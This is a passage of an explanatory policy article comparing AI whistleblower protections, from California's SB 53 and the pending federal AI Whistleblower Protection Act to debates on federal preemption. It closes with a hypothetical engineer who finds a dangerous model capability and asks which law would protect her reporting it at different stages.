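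Nobody has established which companies asked for which changes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he couldn't remember the details. The Senate committee supplied records but disclosed no direct communications with him or his staff. Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group. Anthropic gave what his spokesman called "technical assistance" and later publicly supported the bill.

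Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, so some of the criticism of the law goes too far. San Francisco Public Press wrote in a table that it gives no protection before harm occurs. That is true of most "critical safety incidents", but the term mainly determines which employees the law covers and what companies have to report. A whistleblower needs reasonable cause to believe their claim about how much damage a risk would cause. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said they would have to "demonstrably prove" it, which is a much higher standard. Still, I suspect many engineers would hesitate to estimate the number of deaths from something that has never happened.

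Employees who report early suspicions through the anonymous internal channel at the largest companies may not be protected from retaliation. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause. LawAI notes that if she reports an honest hunch and her manager works out who sent it, she may therefore have no claim under SB 53, even though she used the channel correctly. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

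If a company retaliates, the state can fine it up to $10,000, which is 0.002 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large" under the law. A lawsuit is a more serious threat. SB 53 uses the divided burden of proof and lets a court award lawyers' fees. A court can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. The temporary order may be the most useful part of the law for someone who might otherwise wait years for a judgment.

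It is too early to know how often anyone has used these protections. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about covered employees' reports. Few reports could mean either that companies are handling concerns well or that their staff don't trust the law.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. They said that AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former employees from approaching the government, a concern similar to Kokotajlo's experience (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

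The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is broader than SB 53. It covers all employees and independent contractors, including former ones. It has no minimum number of deaths and no list of qualifying incidents. A worker could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. If the employer punished her, she could get her job back with double back pay. No contract could make her give up these rights or take the dispute to arbitration first.

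| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Not passed |
| Who could report a danger | Employees responsible for safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Size of the danger | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Substantial and specific" |
| Members of Congress | Probably not | Yes |
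| Journalists | No | No |
| Main remedies | Damages, lawyers' fees, early court orders | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, lawyers' fees |

The bill may not protect very early warnings, because it covers reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, or of conduct the worker reasonably believes to be such a failure, rather than reports of a danger alone. An engineer who discovers a fault on Monday and writes to a regulator on Tuesday may have reported it before the company has had time to respond. She would be safer if she told her manager first and gave the company a short deadline, so the bill may encourage internal reporting without requiring it.

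The bill may also give workers only 90 days to file their initial complaint. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but that period applies to lawsuits in federal court. A worker can sue only after she has complained to the Department of Labor and waited 180 days without a final decision. For the complaint itself, the bill uses the procedures of the aviation whistleblower law, which has a 90-day limit. Unless Congress clarifies this, a worker who relied on the six-year period could lose her case by missing the 90-day deadline.

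The bill has broad support but has not moved far. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups wrote to the chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects.

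That attempt failed, and Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. It had not become law by early December, when Congress was still negotiating the defence bill. Unfinished bills expire when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to start again if the protections don't pass by then. Jacob Coxon's warning appeared about two weeks before Grassley's September attempt, but unusual public attention and a finished proposal had not been enough to get the protections passed.

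### Whether federal law would displace state protection

Congress could also weaken existing protections. A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws, and technology companies have asked for a single national standard. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June 2026, would protect whistleblowers and preempt for three years state laws on how companies develop models, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

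The draft's authors later split it into several bills. The safety rules went into the Frontier Act, which would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of co-author Lori Trahan. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes her co-author, Jay Obernolte, calling the process "frustratingly slow".

As introduced, the Frontier Act would probably have weakened SB 53's whistleblower section without abolishing it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include whistleblowing, and the bill would leave generally applicable laws alone, which should include California's general whistleblower statute. But SB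 53 lets employees report both catastrophic dangers and violations of its transparency rules. If federal law replaced those rules, employees could still report the dangers but would have fewer state violations to report.

Trahan has since proposed a less damaging version. Her outline of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, so it was unclear who would decide which law is stronger. Whistleblower protections can be hard to rank, because a federal law might cover more workers than California's but offer them slower remedies.

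Senators were discussing a separate proposal in September. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that part of it would block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, so the proposal had poor prospects.

In December 2025 Trump tried to restrain state laws without Congress by ordering the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but pressure from the White House can help stop one from passing. A Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia,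 plans to reintroduce it.

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes the main argument for a single standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that conflicting state rules are hard for national companies to follow and especially costly for small ones. The argument makes sense for product rules, because a company may be unable to satisfy two states that demand different things. It is weaker for whistleblower laws, because a company that never punishes anyone for an honest safety report complies with all of them.

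Fiefia replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The danger for workers is that Congress could suspend state protections immediately and take years to replace them. By early December 2026, Congress had neither suspended nor replaced them, and SB 53 remained in force.

### One engineer at three moments

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests models for a large AI company. Her results suggest that an unreleased model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, and she thinks an attack could kill hundreds of people. The table shows whether each law would protect her if she reported this to the government at different times.

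| Law | Before launch | After launch | After resigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Only if the company has already broken a law | Yes, if the launch broke a law | Unclear for a first report |
| SB 53 | Yes, if she is a covered employee | Yes, and she can also report breaches of its transparency rules | Unclear for a first report |
| EU directive, if she worked in Paris | Yes, if a breach has occurred or is very likely | Yes, if there is a breach | Yes, on the same terms |
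| Federal bill, if it passed | Yes, if the company has failed to respond properly | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms |

Before the launch she depends heavily on SB 53. The model hasn't hurt anybody and the company may not have broken any law, but the danger is of a kind and size that SB 53 covers. Her job is to test for it, so she is very likely a covered employee. She can tell her manager and the attorney general on the same day. A colleague in sales who reads her results and reports the same danger would probably have no protection.

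Her position improves after the launch. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, and to follow its own safety framework. If the summary omits her results, or the framework prohibited selling a model like this, the company may have broken the law. California's general statute then protects any employee who reports the violation, including the colleague in sales. More people can therefore speak safely after the launch, although by then more people can also use the model.

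A worker who resigns no longer has a salary for the company to take away, but SB 53 may not help her if she first reports the danger after leaving, because it refers to employees and does not mention former ones. She has a much clearer claim if she reported while she still worked there and the company forced her out for it. California's general statute also forbids a new employer from punishing her for a protected report she made in an earlier job.

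Her exit papers now matter more. SB 53 prevents the company from using a contract to stop a covered employee from taking this danger to the attorney general. It does not mention agreements like OpenAI's, which used vested equity to discourage public criticism. If she signs one and then writes a newspaper essay, she may lose her equity even if the essay contains no secrets. If she publishes her test results, the company could sue her for breach of confidentiality whether or not she signed an exit agreement.

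She is therefore best protected if she reports the danger in writing to her manager and the attorney general before she resigns. That also gives the company a chance to stop the launch. But she has this protection only if SB 53 covers the danger. If her tests had shown instead that the model encourages lonely users to harm themselves, one at a time, she would not be protected until the company broke some other law, most likely after the model had gone on sale.
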